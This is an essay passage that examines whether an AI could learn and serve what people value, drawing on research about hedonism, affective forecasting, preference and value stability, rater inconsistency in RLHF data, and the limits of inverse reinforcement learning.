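The other reply accepts that people want things besides happiness, but denies that getting those things makes their own lives better. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest that people prefer the real life to an identical simulated one because the real one does some good in the world. If so, the preference is a moral judgement, not a judgement about which life is better for the person living it. A mother who gives up pleasure for her child may act well and still be worse off. This is a respectable defence of hedonism as a theory of well-being, but anyone who uses it has to give up the claim that happiness is what people want. A machine built on it would therefore give people what a disputed theory counts as good for them, and some of them will want something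 else.

### Choosing the less happy option

Answers about far-fetched cases like the experience machine may not carry over to ordinary ones. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked about jobs, rent and holidays instead. One question compared a job that paid $80,000 a year and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night with one that paid $140,000 and allowed six. Respondents were asked which job would give them a happier life and which they would choose. The economists put 13 such dilemmas to 2,699 people: patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University.

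The two answers matched 83% of the time. When they differed, it was usually in the same direction. Among the Denver patients, 12% thought more sleep would make them happier but would take the money, while only 1% thought the money would make them happier but would choose the sleep. The gap was wider for decisions that students had named as important in their lives. Given a choice between following their interests and a more practical career, 35% of the students who expected a difference thought following their interests would make them happier but chose the practical career, while 3% did the opposite. As a check, the economists also offered a choice between an apple and an orange, and the answers conflicted only 5% of the time.

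To find out what else people wanted, Benjamin and colleagues had the students rate each option on 11 other things, such as health, romance and sense of purpose. Expected happiness predicted choices better than all the others combined. It accounted for 38% of the variation in how strongly students favoured one option, and adding the rest raised this only to 41%. When all 12 were analysed together, one extra point of happiness on a seven-point scale went with 0.46 of a point on the six-point scale for choice. The next largest figures were 0.12 for a sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over one's life and for the happiness of one's family, and 0.06 for social status. These four associations are modest but probably not noise. They remained when the economists surveyed 230 of the students a second time, weeks or months later, and used the differences between their answers to correct for carelessness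 or wavering.

The 83% could be somewhat too low, because people asked two similar questions in a row may assume the answers should differ. When separate groups answered one question each, the average gap between choice and predicted happiness shrank from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4.

The survey can't settle whether people who chose the less happy option were making a mistake, because it recorded what they would choose and not whether they were right to. The psychologist Christopher Hsee thinks people often do make a mistake, because they give too little weight to how they will feel and too much to things they can count. His account fits the choices about money well. In all seven dilemmas that involved money, more people chose the richer option than expected it to make them happier. The account fits a sense of purpose and the happiness of one's family badly, since neither is easy to count.

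People in the survey also didn't have to live with their answers, but a 2014 follow-up looked at a decision with real consequences. American medical students rank the hospitals where they hope to train, and the economists asked students from 23 schools how happy they expected to be at each of their top four. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*, the rankings matched expected happiness and life satisfaction about 70% to 80% of the time. Some students put prestige or their spouse's preference first. Carelessness is unlikely to explain those choices, because the students had thought about the decision for years.

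Daniel Kahneman, who won a Nobel Prize for work on human judgement, gave up research on happiness for a related reason. He told an interviewer in 2018 that people want to maximise "their satisfaction with themselves and with their lives". A designer could replace a happiness goal with a satisfaction goal, which would help a little. In the Denver survey, choices conflicted with expected life satisfaction 11% of the time and with either measure of happiness 17% of the time. So a machine that always picked the more satisfying option would still go against the person's choice in about one case in nine, and there is no reason to think those would be the unimportant ones.

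### How well people forecast their feelings

The students who chose the practical career were weighing it against a prediction of happiness, and such predictions, which psychologists call affective forecasts, can be wrong. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025), a review of the field, divides these forecasts into four parts: whether the feeling will be good or bad, which emotion it will be, how strong it will be, and how long it will last. People are very good at predicting whether a feeling will be good or bad. Most of their errors are about strength and duration, which they tend to overestimate. The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, who did much of the early work, called this the impact bias.

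In one of Gilbert and Wilson's best-known studies, from 1998, university teachers predicted that failing to get a permanent post would make them much less happy for years. But teachers whose universities had turned them down were about as happy as those who had got the post. Gilbert and Wilson offered two main explanations. People forget how good they are at coping with bad news. They also picture the event and leave out everything around it, so someone looking forward to a day at the beach doesn't think of sunburn and wet, sandy clothes. A weakness of the study is that different people made the predictions and reported the outcomes.

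Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argued that part of the error came from the questions. A typical study asked people how happy they would feel about Barack Obama's election, and afterwards asked how happy they were feeling in general. Suppose a woman predicts 8 out of 10, and after the election she is delighted with the result but has a cold. She rates her general mood 6, and the researchers record an error of two points, even though she may have predicted her feelings about the election perfectly. Levine's team found that people predicted the strength of their feelings fairly well when both questions were about the event.

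In *The impact bias is alive and well*, Wilson and Gilbert (2013) accused the critics of leaving out many contrary studies, miscoding others, and lumping together conditions designed to produce opposite effects. The two sides agreed on more than the tone suggests. Levine's team allowed that people may overestimate how long their feelings will last, and duration matters most for an operation that Ruth would live with for years. The critics' point also matters for any machine that uses her forecast. If it asks how she would feel about having a device in her chest, she may answer accurately, but if it then treats her answer as a forecast of her general mood, some of the error will be the machine's.

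Most of the early studies dealt with rare events, but in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) followed 209 people in Australia through an ordinary week. Each evening the participants predicted their feelings for the next day on a scale from 0 to 100, and during the day they answered up to nine phone prompts about how they felt. They slightly overestimated both their positive feelings, by about 3 points, and their negative ones, by about 6. In a second study, 69 people named each morning the thing they were least looking forward to, then rated it in the evening. It turned out about 0.16 points less bad than they had expected on a five-point scale.

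Moeck and colleagues describe these errors as small, which is true for a single day, but predictions for the whole week were worse. On average, people expected their negative feelings to reach about 40 points but reported about 24 when asked in the moment. When they looked back at the end of the week, they reported about 32, which halved the error. So a machine that monitored Ruth's mood minute by minute would record a larger forecasting error than one that asked her on Sunday how the week had gone.

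When people choose between options, ranking them correctly matters more than forecasting the exact level of feeling. Someone who overestimates the misery of both surgery and depression by 10 points can still tell which she would mind more. An earlier meta-analysis that the Australian team cites found that forecasts tend to be wrong about levels but right in relative terms. The new data are consistent with this, though the link between forecast and feeling is loose. When a person predicted 10 points more positive feeling than usual for her, she had about 2.6 points more the next day. These predictions were also about ordinary days, of which everyone has had thousands, and nobody has had that much practice with electrodes in the brain.

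The errors in people's forecasts of happiness are too uneven to correct with a simple rule, such as reducing every forecast by a fifth. Feng and Lu (2026), in *Divergent directions of bias*, compared younger and older adults and found that the two groups erred in different directions. People don't reliably correct themselves either. *The hedonic expectancy gap* (2026) cites evidence that they misremember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were, which leaves them with little reason to make better ones.

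### Would a machine forecast better?

A superintelligence might well predict Ruth's feelings better than she can, but we can learn little about this from present evidence. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) tested four language models on 64,000 people from 64 countries. Each model received a short profile of a person, giving details such as age, education and health, and estimated how satisfied that person was with life. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) repeated the test with six newer models and 93,901 people. The newer models largely reproduced the differences between social and economic groups, but made individuals look much more alike than they are. That is a serious fault in an adviser to someone like Ruth, who has to decide whether she would respond to an operation as the average patient does.

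Both studies also had the models estimate people's present satisfaction, which the people already knew. A useful test would have a model and a patient each predict, before a treatment, how the patient will feel a year later, and then compare both predictions with what she reports. Apparently nobody has published such a test. The model could have an advantage because it could draw on the records of thousands of earlier patients, as PETRUSHKA does for antidepressants. Gilbert and Wilson's work gives some reason to expect the model's predictions to be more accurate, at least about how long a disappointment lasts.

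If it did win, Ruth would have a good reason to revise her forecast. She might then accept the operation without anyone overruling her. Or she might be like the students who expected to be happier following their interests but chose the career anyway. A better forecast would then give her nothing to correct, because she never disagreed about how she would feel. The machine also couldn't settle the question by operating first and asking her afterwards. She might well say she wanted to keep the electrodes, but about half of De Brigard's students wanted to keep a life that most people refuse when offered it from outside.

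## How often do people's judgements and values change?

Ruth might well see the electrodes differently if they had lifted her mood for a year. The fickleness objection is the bolder claim that people's judgements change even when little or nothing in their lives has. Published estimates of how often this happens range from about 6% to more than half, partly because researchers count different things as a change.

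### Four reasons for a different answer

Suppose Ruth says no to an operation on Monday and yes on Thursday. She may have misread Thursday's form and ticked the wrong box, a careless error that isn't evidence of her view of the operation.

Now suppose the machine asks which of two makes of stimulator she would rather have. She has never thought about it, but she will probably pick one to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call this a non-attitude, an answer from someone with no view on the matter. The political scientist Philip Converse made the idea famous in 1964 with a study of public opinion. On several political issues, people's earlier answers hardly predicted their later ones, as if many were answering at random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) add in *Position*, a paper on the human ratings that companies use to train AI, that survey results can shift dramatically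 once "I don't know" is an option.

A constructed preference is one a person forms while answering a question, using whatever the question brings to mind. People choose differently when told that 90% of patients survive a treatment than when told that 10% die. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that the way a question is asked can even reverse a preference. Offered one bet with a good chance of a small prize and another with a small chance of a large prize, many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. A person could give the same two answers every time, so repeating either question would never reveal the conflict. Slovic concluded in 1995 that people often have no complete ranking of their options in advance, and form one when asked.

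Finally, Ruth may really have changed her mind, perhaps after talking to someone who had the operation or thinking about it for three more days. A machine that has only a no and a yes can't tell whether she changed her mind or wrote the wrong answer by mistake, though Thursday's answer should count only in the first case.

### Who should get the kidney?

The cleanest way to measure short-term instability is to ask people the same question again. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues did this in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), asking participants which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient: years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, years of life the transplant would add, risk of rejection, expected working hours, obesity, past drinking and past violent crimes. There were up to five sessions of 60 choices each,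 about 45 hours apart on average. Six of the choices came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and swapped the patients' positions on the screen to stop people from recognising the repeats.

Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, and the results cover only them. One measure, response stability, is the share of times a person gave her usual answer to a repeated choice:

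response stability = times she gave her more frequent answer / times she saw the choice

Someone who saw a choice six times and picked patient A five times scores 5/6, or 83%. On average, people departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice.

Those figures reflect more inconsistency than they seem to, because whichever answer a person gives more often counts as her "usual" one. Someone who tossed a coin at each of six showings would, on average, depart from her usual answer only 34% of the time, so a rate of 20% is more than halfway from perfect consistency to guessing. If someone gives her usual answer 80% of the time, any two of her answers will conflict 32% of the time.

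People answered most consistently when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less consistently when the facts were evenly divided. They were also less consistent if they took more of the facts into account, and slightly less if they took longer to answer. Carelessness alone doesn't easily explain this, since careless people should be inconsistent on easy choices too and would probably answer fast. They seem more likely to have been constructing an answer from considerations that nearly balanced.

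The other measure, model stability, concerns a person's way of deciding instead of her single answers. For each session, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model that gave the facts weights and predicted that person's choices. They then let the models from two sessions choose between 10,000 random pairs of patients, counted how often the models agreed, and corrected for luck:

model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

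If two models agree on 80% of the pairs and chance alone would give 50%, the score is 0.6. Scores fell as the gap between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak, at −0.12. Some of the disagreement must also come from the method. Sixty choices are not many for estimating the weights of eight facts, so two models of a person who had not changed would still sometimes disagree.

People who were steady on one measure were mostly steady on the other. When the researchers split people at the middle of each scale, 147 were steady on both and 153 unsteady on both. The steady group relied more and more on the one fact they cared about most. They may have been getting tired and taking a shortcut, or they may have been working out what they really thought, which would be a real change of mind. The researchers admit they can't tell which from the choices alone. The unsteady group used more of the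 facts and kept changing how much weight they gave each one.

Unsteady answers can make people's choices harder for AI to predict. Keswani and colleagues also trained models on some of the choices and tested them on the rest. Models trained on one person's answers had error rates up to 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unsteady on both measures than for the steady group. With a small language model trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points. For the unsteady group, errors also tended to increase with the number of choices since training. Some of these errors are unavoidable because no model can match both answers when a person answers the same question in two ways, though learning methods differ in how well they handle this.

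Even people who finished all five sessions took only about eight days, which is too short to show slow changes of mind. The 404 participants who kept coming back may also be more conscientious than most. They were members of the public deciding about strangers, on a question few of them had faced before. Ruth has had twenty years to think about her depression, so her answers may well be steadier than theirs.

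### A greeting that scored 10, 50 and 100

Companies train chatbots on ratings that people give in passing, often about matters much less serious than decisions about kidneys. Ghafouri and colleagues examined two sets of such ratings. In PRISM, people talked to chatbots and scored the replies. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible).

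Ghafouri and colleagues used a program that compares the meaning of sentences to find cases in which one person had rated two items with very similar prompts. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart. By this definition, 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

These rates don't measure how often people contradict themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had the same prompt, but only 65 also had the same chatbot reply. In more than half of the pairs, then, the person had scored two different replies, and one may have been better. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are counted. According to an appendix to the paper, applying the same similarity threshold to a pool of 43,933 pairs from PRISM shows that 54.9% of them are inconsistent.

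The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. It rests on seven pairs of requests, and for four of them the researchers thought one request was worse than the other. In one of these pairs, both requests asked how to win the trust of children online, but the children were under 12 in one version and 14 to 16 in the other. In 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the rater had given the worse request the higher score, as the researchers thought a sensible person would.

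The three remaining pairs are a better test of wording, because the researchers judged that both versions asked for the same thing. Here 71% of people scored the two versions within 15 points of each other, and 17% scored them more than 30 points apart. Gaps of more than 30 points occurred for 5% of people on two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, but for 24% on two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person scored one version of the reactor request 100 and the other 0. The average scores for the two versions were 80 and 65, so raters as a group found one wording more alarming. The wording alone could explain this difference, or people may have noticed a difference in meaning that the researchers dismissed.

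Some people in PRISM also scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once. One person wrote "Hello", got a polite greeting and an offer of help, and scored this 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 such repeats. They put 25 down to non-attitudes, including the greeting, since it's hard to see what anyone could have against it. They classed 14 as constructed preferences. For instance, when a chatbot gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, one person scored it 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the next. Another 4 looked like careless errors, such as a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the prompt. The last one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

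These 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected only repeated ratings whose scores differed by at least 15 points. The sorting also relied on their own judgement of what a person could plausibly have a view about. They classed all 18 inconsistencies about greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes because they could think of no preference that would explain them, but a hurried rater who barely looked at the scale could also have given those scores.

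The paper claims that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. Its measure of inconsistency, which differs from the earlier ones, compares how much a person's scores vary among requests on one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary among requests picked at random. But PluriHarms deliberately mixes mild and severe requests, so raters who distinguish carefully between them will also have scores that vary a lot, and the measure will partly count their good judgement as inconsistency.

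The 18.6% also seems to combine two results from an appendix on simulated panels of five raters. When the panels excluded the less consistent half of raters, the verdict flipped for 17 of the 150 requests. When they excluded the more consistent half, it flipped for 11. Together that makes 28 requests, or 18.7%. So removing the less consistent half flips about 11% of verdicts, not much more than the 7% flipped by removing the more consistent half. Li and colleagues also chose requests so that about two thirds would fall in the middle of the range from harmless to harmful, where a verdict is easiest to flip, so the share would presumably be lower for everyday requests.

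Ghafouri and colleagues are still right that a score doesn't necessarily reflect a preference, and the greeting is a good example. But most scores can't be like the greeting's. Li and colleagues found that AI safety models predicted a person's harm scores significantly better after adapting to that person's earlier scores, and adapting would not have helped if the scores were mostly random.

### Values over the years

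A person who wavers when choosing between two kidney patients may still hold the same values year after year. Psychologists have studied this with a scheme by Shalom Schwartz, who distinguishes ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare and for nature). Hedonism here means how much pleasure matters to a person, not the theory that only pleasure matters. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with compatible values such as power and achievement next to each other and values that tend to conflict, such as stimulation and security, on opposite sides.

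Panel studies ask the same people about their values again years later. They usually report a retest correlation, which measures how consistently people rank relative to one another. The correlation for security, for example, is 1 if people stay in the same order, from those who care most about it to those who care least, and 0 if the earlier order doesn't help predict the later one. A shift that everyone shares doesn't affect the correlation.

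*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people from 2008 to 2020, making it the longest of these studies to treat most of Schwartz's values separately. The average correlation between people's scores on the same value was 0.53 between consecutive surveys, which were one to three years apart, and 0.44 over the full twelve years.

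People's values seem to have been more stable than these two correlations suggest. If the scores follow a bell curve, the one-year correlation of 0.53 means that about 32% of people switched between the upper and lower halves of the ranking. The twelve-year correlation of 0.44 means that about 35% did. If people's values were steadily drifting, eleven more years should have made far more difference. Most of the movement after one year must therefore come from something that doesn't accumulate, such as passing moods or the crudeness of a short questionnaire (it measured stimulation by a single item, "an exciting life"). If this noise was about equally large each time, dividing 0.44 by 0.53 removes it. The result, 0.83, is a rough estimate of how stable the underlying order was over the eleven extra years.

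Other studies fit this reading. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, used a questionnaire made for Schwartz's scheme, whereas the Dutch team had to adapt an older one. They followed 270 people aged 20 to 28, when values should change most, and still found average correlations of 0.69 and 0.77 over four-year gaps. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* reports correlations of 0.71 to 0.78 for four broad groups of values, and little change in the averages. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, call the values of 3,962 adults "highly stable" over three years.

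Some values change permanently, mostly in young people. Among teenagers, *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* reports correlations of only 0.30 to 0.56 between values measured three years apart. In the Dutch panel, the correlation over twelve years was 0.34 for people born between 1980 and 1992, compared with 0.47 for those born between 1946 and 1964. The younger group came to care more about security and self-direction, and less about excitement and social recognition. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) found in two German panels, covering 18 and 26 years, that values kept changing up to about the age of 40.

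These changes follow the pattern we would expect if people's outlooks had changed, which careless answers would not produce. According to *The structure of intraindividual value change*, when a value becomes more important to someone, compatible values tend to rise slightly and conflicting ones fall. For example, someone who starts to care more about security usually starts to care less about thrills. Vecchione's team found the same pattern among young adults.

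In the Dutch panel, the average importance people placed on pleasure did not change over the twelve years in any of the four generations, though younger generations valued it more than older ones. Individuals still shifted relative to one another, with a correlation of 0.43 over time, so the steady averages don't mean that each person's view was steady.

Values that matter more to a person also tend to be more stable. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, surveyed 2,875 Australians twice, two years apart. The average correlation between the two surveys for 20 narrower values was 0.55, much as in the Netherlands. Around the 80th percentile of importance, where a value matters more to a person than to most people, the researchers estimated an average of 0.77. For achievement, the correlation rose from 0.33 around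 the 20th percentile to 0.90 around the 80th, and for hedonism from 0.31 to 0.73. Benevolence and security were exceptions, perhaps because nearly everyone feels some pressure to care about them.

The people in these panels are not quite typical. Only 24% of the original Dutch sample answered all seven surveys, and they were older and slightly better educated than those who dropped out. Since older people's values change less, true stability in the population is probably a little lower. All of this evidence also comes from fairly rich countries.

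### Do people see it coming?

Even slow change could be a problem if people don't expect it, because they might commit a machine to their present wishes for ever. In *The end of history illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson reported that people do underestimate how much they will change. The researchers asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some said how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. The researchers could compare, for example, what 30-year-olds predicted with what 40-year-olds remembered, since both concern the years from 30 to 40. At every age, people thought they had changed a lot but would change relatively little from now on.

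The comparison depends on the 40-year-olds remembering correctly. Jarrett (2013), in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study had no data on how much anyone had actually changed. If people exaggerate how different they used to be, the predictions may be accurate.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a subtler objection, which Berreby explained in a column for Big Think. Small predicted changes don't prove that people expect to stay as they are. Suppose there is a 30% chance that your favourite food will be different in ten years, and the same chance for your favourite music, hobby, holiday and best friend. The best guess for each is "no change", yet if the five are independent, the chance that at least one changes is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. Similarly, if you think you are equally likely to become a point more or a point less outgoing, your best single prediction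 is your present score, even though you are sure it will change by a point.

To avoid relying on memory, researchers need to follow the same people over time. In *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, Harris and Busseri (2019) followed 2,390 American adults, whose average age was 55. They compared how satisfied people expected to be with their lives in ten years and how satisfied they later were. Most people either predicted accurately or expected too much change, whereas the illusion is to expect too little. Quoidbach (2020) and his co-authors replied that the analysis compared averages, which hide change when some people's satisfaction rises and other people's falls. Busseri and Harris (2020) stood by their result in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*.

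The illusion is so far unproven. The American study measured life satisfaction, which is not a value, so it can't settle whether people foresee changes in what they care about. The panels roughly support a 60-year-old's expectation of changing little, but a 20-year-old who expected the same would be wrong more often, whatever her reasons.

### Steady values, unsteady answers

The kidney study and the panels conflict less than they seem to. A slight shift in attention can change a person's answer when the things she cares about favour opposite answers almost equally, but not when most of them favour the same one. So her answer can change within days even though her values have hardly changed in ten years.

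Over days, people's judgements change most when a choice is close or when they are scoring something they have no real view about. On the hardest kidney choices, people departed from their usual answer about a fifth of the time. Different wordings of the same request can also produce very different scores, though the best evidence here comes from only three pairs of requests. Over years, values shift most among people under about 40, and when they matter less to the person who holds them.

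It's hard to tell how stable Ruth's refusal is. If she refuses because she wants to go on feeling like herself, and this has long been one of the most important things in her life, it will probably still be important to her in two years. But she also wants to be less depressed, and if the two wishes nearly balance, she could say no on Monday and yes on Thursday without making a mistake or changing her values. The two options would then be almost equally good by her own standards, so it would matter less which answer the machine followed, except that she could still change her mind after refusing but couldn't undo the surgery.

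## Can a machine learn what people value from inconsistent choices?

If Ruth says no on Monday and yes on Thursday to the same question, a machine that learns from her choices has to account for both answers. The standard method treats her inconsistency as information about how strong her preference is, because a person who keeps switching between two options probably doesn't prefer either by much.

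### From choices to scores

The method assumes that people choose the better of two options more often than the worse one, and more reliably when the gap between them is larger. RLHF links scores to choices using the Bradley–Terry model (1952), which sets the odds of choosing A over B equal to e^(s_A − s_B), where s_A and s_B are the options' scores.

Nobody can observe the scores, so the machine estimates them by adjusting them until they make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Suppose someone compares A and B 100 times and picks A 75 times. The best-fitting difference between the scores is the one for which the formula gives A a 75% chance of being picked, so e^(s_A − s_B) = 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, and the difference is ln 3, or about 1.1. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that adding the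 same number to every score changes none of the predictions, so only the differences between scores matter.

Someone who always prefers A but answers at random half the time would also choose A 75% of the time, with 50% coming from her considered answers and 25% from her random ones. The formula would therefore represent her firm preference as a mild one.

In Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), random errors in people's recorded choices made their preferences look weaker but left most of the ranking in place. Wu trained models on a public set of human choices between chatbot answers, after randomly swapping some of the winners and losers. With 10% swapped, the models' accuracy at predicting choices fell by less than one percentage point. But the average gap between the scores of winners and losers shrank more quickly. It halved in a small model when about 16% were swapped, and in a larger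 model when about 33% were.

If the machine only has to choose between A and B, mistaking carelessness for a mild preference does no harm, since A wins either way. The mistake matters when the choice involves risk, as Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) explain in *ResponseRank*. A patient might prefer a successful operation to none, and no operation to a failed one. Whether the operation is worth the risk depends on how much better success would be and how much worse failure would be, and a machine that makes this mistake will get those amounts wrong.

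A third option can help. Suppose the same person also picks B over C 75% of the time. If her preferences are mild, the differences add up to 2.2, and she should pick A over C 90% of the time. If her preferences are firm and she answers at random half the time, she should pick A over C only 75% of the time. But this test assumes she answers at random equally often on every question. If her preferences are firm and she answers at random on only a fifth of the A–C questions, perhaps because they are easier, she should pick A over C 90% of the time, just as she would if her preferences were mild.

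The designers can also ask people how strong their preferences are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people said whether one chatbot answer was "slightly" or "much" better than another, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They favoured the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, which is about as consistent as people were on the hardest kidney choices. The "slightly better" judgements were so much less consistent that the researchers left them out when they tested their models. Kaufmann's team used speed instead, on the theory that people answer faster when they have a stronger preference. In simulations, the team matched the accuracy of the standard method with 61% to 83% of the data. However, the researchers had programmed the simulated people to answer faster when their preferences were stronger, whereas real people may also answer fast because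 they aren't reading.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, when a different consideration decides each comparison. No three scores can follow that order. If a person makes each of these choices 75% of the time, the formula fits them best by giving all three options the same score, so the machine will treat her as if she didn't care which she got.

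### Values and habits of error

Inverse reinforcement learning extends the same idea beyond choices between two options by looking for a reward function that would make someone's behaviour sensible. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the problem in 2000, thought a reward function would often describe behaviour more compactly than a list of actions. Inferring the reward also has a practical advantage over imitation, because a machine that works out where a bad driver wants to go can take her there without copying her mistakes.

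To learn what a person values from her choices, a machine has to separate what she wants from the mistakes she makes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that it can't do this from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function R, which contains her values, and a "planner" p, which contains everything that turns values into actions, including her biases. Her behaviour is p(R). For any behaviour and any values, there is some planner that would produce that behaviour from those values.

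Three of the resulting explanations are especially simple. The person may be a perfect chooser who values doing exactly what she does. She may have the opposite values and always pick what she values least. Or she may have no values and just act this way. All three predict the same actions in every situation, so the machine can't distinguish them by watching her for longer, and the proof already assumes that it can predict her perfectly.

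The worked example has the same problem. Many versions of the formula multiply the difference in scores by a number β, which represents how reliably people choose the better option. If a person picks A 75% of the time, they must think A is better by 1.1 if β = 1, but that B is better by 1.1 if β = −1.

When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Turning a sensible account of someone into the perverse one takes two minus signs, one for the values and one for the planner, so the two programs are almost equally long. The true account is probably longer than the three simple ones, because it has to include details of human error, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay for chocolate, and why it shifts the price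 of wine less. The claim that the true account is longer is a conjecture, and program length depends somewhat on the programming language. The point about minus signs is more secure. It is also more alarming, because a machine that got the sign wrong would work against everything the person wanted.

The result is a practical problem because ordinary explanations of a choice can conflict in the same way, even though nobody seriously believes that people are perfectly perverse. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one holding could beat her hand, Bob has been betting very confidently, and she calls. She may want to win money and have calculated that he is probably bluffing, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he has the winning cards. Similarly, Ruth may have refused the operation because she values having her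 own moods and judged it correctly, or because she wants relief above all but exaggerated the dangers of surgery.

### What breaks the tie

The machine needs assumptions about which values people are likely to have and what counts as reasonable thinking. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions", and compare the need for them to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The Bradley–Terry model already contains one, since it assumes β is positive. People must share many more, because they often agree about who is behaving irrationally.

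But people's judgements of what is rational can change too. In the 1970s Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people a puzzle about risky choices, then argued for one of the answers, and some participants changed their minds about which answer was rational. So the fickleness objection also applies to a machine that relies on people to say which of their choices are mistakes.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests a more principled assumption, called resource rationality, that people make fairly good use of limited time, memory and attention. This rules out the perverse chooser, since always picking the worst option saves no effort. It also means giving more weight to decisions that people have thought about for longer. That seems right for Ruth, who has had twenty years, but it conflicts with the idea that fast answers show strong preferences. The machine can't use speed to decide which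 answers to trust unless it also knows whether someone was fast because the choice was easy or because she was bored.

Another way to break the tie is to learn from cases in which the values are already known. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the movements of simulated robot arms and the goals behind them. The network could then infer new goals from movements alone, even when an arm reached for the wrong place, as long as the error was consistent enough to reverse. Some of the arms reached towards where an object should go without picking it up. A robot trained on the network's estimates moved the object 82% of the way to its destination on average, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true reward, while robots that imitated the gestures made no progress.

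This answers Armstrong and Mindermann's result, but only where somebody can supply the known values. The researchers knew the goals because they had programmed them. To do the same for happiness, a machine would need examples from thousands of patients, showing their true values and the odd ways they act on them. Without such examples, designers have to guess how people go wrong. Schwarzer and colleagues cite work showing that in some settings a tiny error in that guess can produce a very large error in the inferred values.

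### Correcting for known biases

A less ambitious approach is to look for specific, well-studied errors. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, start from a famous example. People read about Linda, a former student activist, and most say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The researchers had a language model estimate how likely it was that a bias had produced each choice, and lowered β for the suspicious ones:

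β = 1 / (1 + e^−k(θ − D))

Here D is the estimated probability of bias, θ is the value of D at which suspected bias starts to count heavily, and k sets how sharply β falls. When β is close to 0, the formula gives each option about a 50% chance whatever the scores are, so the machine learns almost nothing from the choice.

They tested this on questions covering 29 biases, with training data in which three out of four labels favoured the biased answer. A model trained in the usual way answered correctly only 1.8% of the time. With the adjustment, the figure was 67.6%, compared with 42.4% for the model before any of this training. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judging model detected most reliably, but by at most one point for the four that it could hardly detect.

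The biased labels were simulated. For some biases, the judging model tended to pick the wrong answer as the unbiased one, which is the minus-sign problem again. The researchers solved it by using 20 examples of each bias with known answers to find out when to reverse the model's choice.

Nobody has a correct answer against which to check Ruth's decision about the operation. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running experiments have shown people to be less rational. This reply is convincing for Linda but less so for status quo bias, because a judging model might attribute Ruth's refusal to that bias when she simply likes being who she is. The machine would then discount the answer that mattered most to her as noise.

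### Asking better questions

A machine can also consider several explanations at once and ask questions that would tell them apart. Suppose it starts with two explanations it thinks equally likely: a person has mild preferences, or she has firm ones but answers half the questions at random. It asks her to choose between A and C 20 times, and she picks A 18 times. This result is about 4.3 times as probable under the first explanation as under the second, so the machine should now be 81% confident that her preferences are mild. It still gives the second explanation a 19% chance, so it can hold off on a risky plan that would be bad if that explanation were true.

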